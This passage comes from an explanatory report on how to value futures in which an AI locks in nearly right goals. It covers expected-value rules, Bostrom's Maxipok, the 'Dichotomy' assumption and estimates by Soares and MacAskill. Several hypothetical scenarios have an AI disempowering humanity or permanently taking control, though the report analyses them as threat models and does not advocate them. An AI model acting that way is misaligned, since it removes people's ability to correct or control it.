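| A pandemic kills all humans but spares most mammals | Another species or aliens | 0.075 |
| A disaster kills all life on Earth | Aliens | 0.05 |
| An AI builds common-sense utopia and never leaves the solar system | Aliens | 0.05 |
| An AI fills the universe with something worth 0.03 | Nobody | 0.03 |
| An AI fills the universe with paperclips | Nobody | 0 |

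On these assumptions, the expanding AI with a goal worth 0.03 is worse than a pandemic that kills everyone. The AI that stays at home is also slightly worse than the pandemic, because it keeps Earth from producing a successor and adds almost no value on a linear view. Only the AI that makes paperclips causes the kind of extinction that the scale counts as zero. So the claim that any future worth more than 0 beats extinction holds when the alternative is a paperclip maximizer, but may not hold when it is a natural disaster.

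The other rules change in the same way. If extinction is worth $r$, designers should accept a lock-in instead of holding out only if

$$v > p + (1 - p)\,r.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.075$, the lock-in has to be worth about 0.17 instead of 0.1.

The value of $r$ is extremely uncertain. Soares expects alien civilizations to be better than an empty universe, but he has put the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at only one to two or one to three. If most are not, their civilizations could be nearly worthless, and $r$ would shrink. He also expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so he thinks the fate of a great many stars depends on what humanity does. $r$ could also be negative. MacAskill points out that people who fear terrible futures might still oppose human extinction if they thought an alien civilization was more likely than humanity to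 create one.

An AI that replaces humanity might itself be a valuable successor. Moorhouse distinguishes people who think a great future has to carry on recognizably human values from those who think it has to be radically different, perhaps even in who lives there. The two groups could agree on every fact about such an AI but disagree about whether its future is worth close to 0 or close to 1. Under the standard this report uses, the answer depends on which view people would agree with after long reflection.

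### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic" loss of its potential. A nearly right lock-in is permanent by assumption, so whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the loss is drastic. The loss is clearly not drastic if the lock-in is worth 0.95 and clearly drastic if it is worth 0.03, but the definition sets no threshold between them.

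An existential catastrophe can happen without human extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI that disempowers humanity, creates a future of almost no value and keeps humans alive as we have conserved giant pandas. Conversely, if a pandemic killed all humans and another species later rebuilt a flourishing civilization, human extinction would not have ended Earth-originating intelligent life.

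The vagueness of "drastic" matters for Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Suppose a guaranteed lock-in is worth 0.4. If anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, someone who follows Maxipok would give up the lock-in for a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction, even though that gamble is worth only 0.01. If the threshold is 0.3, the same person would choose the lock-in over a 99% chance of the best feasible future and a 1% chance of extinction, even though that gamble is worth 0.99. Both choices are serious mistakes by expected value, and moving the threshold only replaces one mistake with the other.

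Maxipok would work well if hardly any futures had middling value. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people who expect superintelligent AI often hold a similar belief, that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment. If they are right, locking in nearly right goals will almost always lead to a future that is either close to the best or close to worthless.

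One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilization that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to ideal, so one that achieves 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep their present preferences. The argument is even weaker for a permanent AI, because a future worth 0.01 can't improve if nothing can change the goal that steers it. The argument could apply only if the goal itself included continuing to revise the AI's values.

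Another argument depends on value having a ceiling low enough that most surviving civilizations would approach it, but high enough that today's world hasn't already done so. Forethought adds that even if good futures cluster near a ceiling, bad ones can have any value below zero, so making a terrible future less terrible could still be worth a great deal.

Dichotomy could also hold if the best uses of resources were vastly better than almost all the others. Forethought makes this precise by asking whether near-best uses are, on average, more than a thousand times as good as the other likely uses that have positive value. It takes no position, because the evidence conflicts. The perceived intensity of light and sound grows roughly with the logarithm of their physical intensity, and some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly. That would make extreme differences less likely within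 one kind of experience, though not between different kinds.

Forethought also asks readers to choose between ten years as good throughout as the best moments of their lives, and ten years that are neutral except for three days of the best possible experience. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. Forethought finds the first option either better or not clearly worse, but suggests that people may fail to imagine what minds designed for happiness could feel.

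Even if only one use of resources has much value, a future that devotes just part of its resources to that use can have a value anywhere between 0 and 1. Forethought is considering rival groups that divide space between them. A single permanent AI could produce the same result if its goal had several parts and it divided its resources among them, as in the earlier logarithmic case.

Moral uncertainty also produces expected values in the middle of the range. Suppose a lock-in is worth 0.02 on one moral view and 0.9 on another, and someone finds the two views equally plausible. Its expected value is 0.46 if the scale means the same on both views, although its value isn't near the middle on either one. Forethought notes that Dichotomy could still hold under this kind of averaging if the best futures were far more valuable on the views that support it, but finds no good reason to think they are.

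To state Maxipok more precisely, Forethought divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let $P_b$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action and $K_b$ the average value of the future in that case, and let $P_x$ and $K_x$ be the same quantities with the action. The change in expected value is

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the second is the change in how good the surviving futures are. Maxipok is then the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best on the first term. Suppose humanity starts with MacAskill's illustrative figures, an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a value of 0.1 for the surviving futures. A permanent AI would remove all remaining risk but produce a future worth 0.05. The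 first term is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the second is 1 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −0.05, so switching on the AI loses 0.03. If the AI's future is worth 0.12 instead, both terms are 0.02 and the gain is 0.04. Someone who followed Maxipok and counted both futures as OK would switch on either AI.

MacAskill's figures also make it hard to set a high threshold for catastrophe. If surviving futures are worth less than 0.1 on average, a threshold of 0.5 would count most of them as catastrophes, even if humans stayed in control and nothing dramatic happened.

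### Two sets of estimates

Soares published much more polarized estimates in 2022, though he called them very rough and off the cuff. He thought a "strong utopia" with at least 95% of the future's potential value was practically certain if people aimed a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If they built a misaligned one, he put a 90% chance on a universe with little or no conscious experience and a 10% chance on one that was better than nothing.

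MacAskill expects surviving futures to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value on average. Much of the apparent conflict between his view and these figures comes from different assumptions. Soares assumes that a superintelligence carries out people's ideal values. MacAskill assumes only that humanity avoids catastrophe, after which people might use obedient AI systems to pursue mistaken or selfish aims. Both could therefore expect humanity to do badly with AI systems that are merely obedient.

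Neither set of numbers is an estimate of $v$ for a nearly right goal. In the discussion of Soares's estimates, one participant took "misaligned" to cover any AI that permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what people wanted, whether the result is close to that or wildly different. On that reading, Soares's 10% is compatible with near misses usually being wonderful, provided he expects them to be rare.
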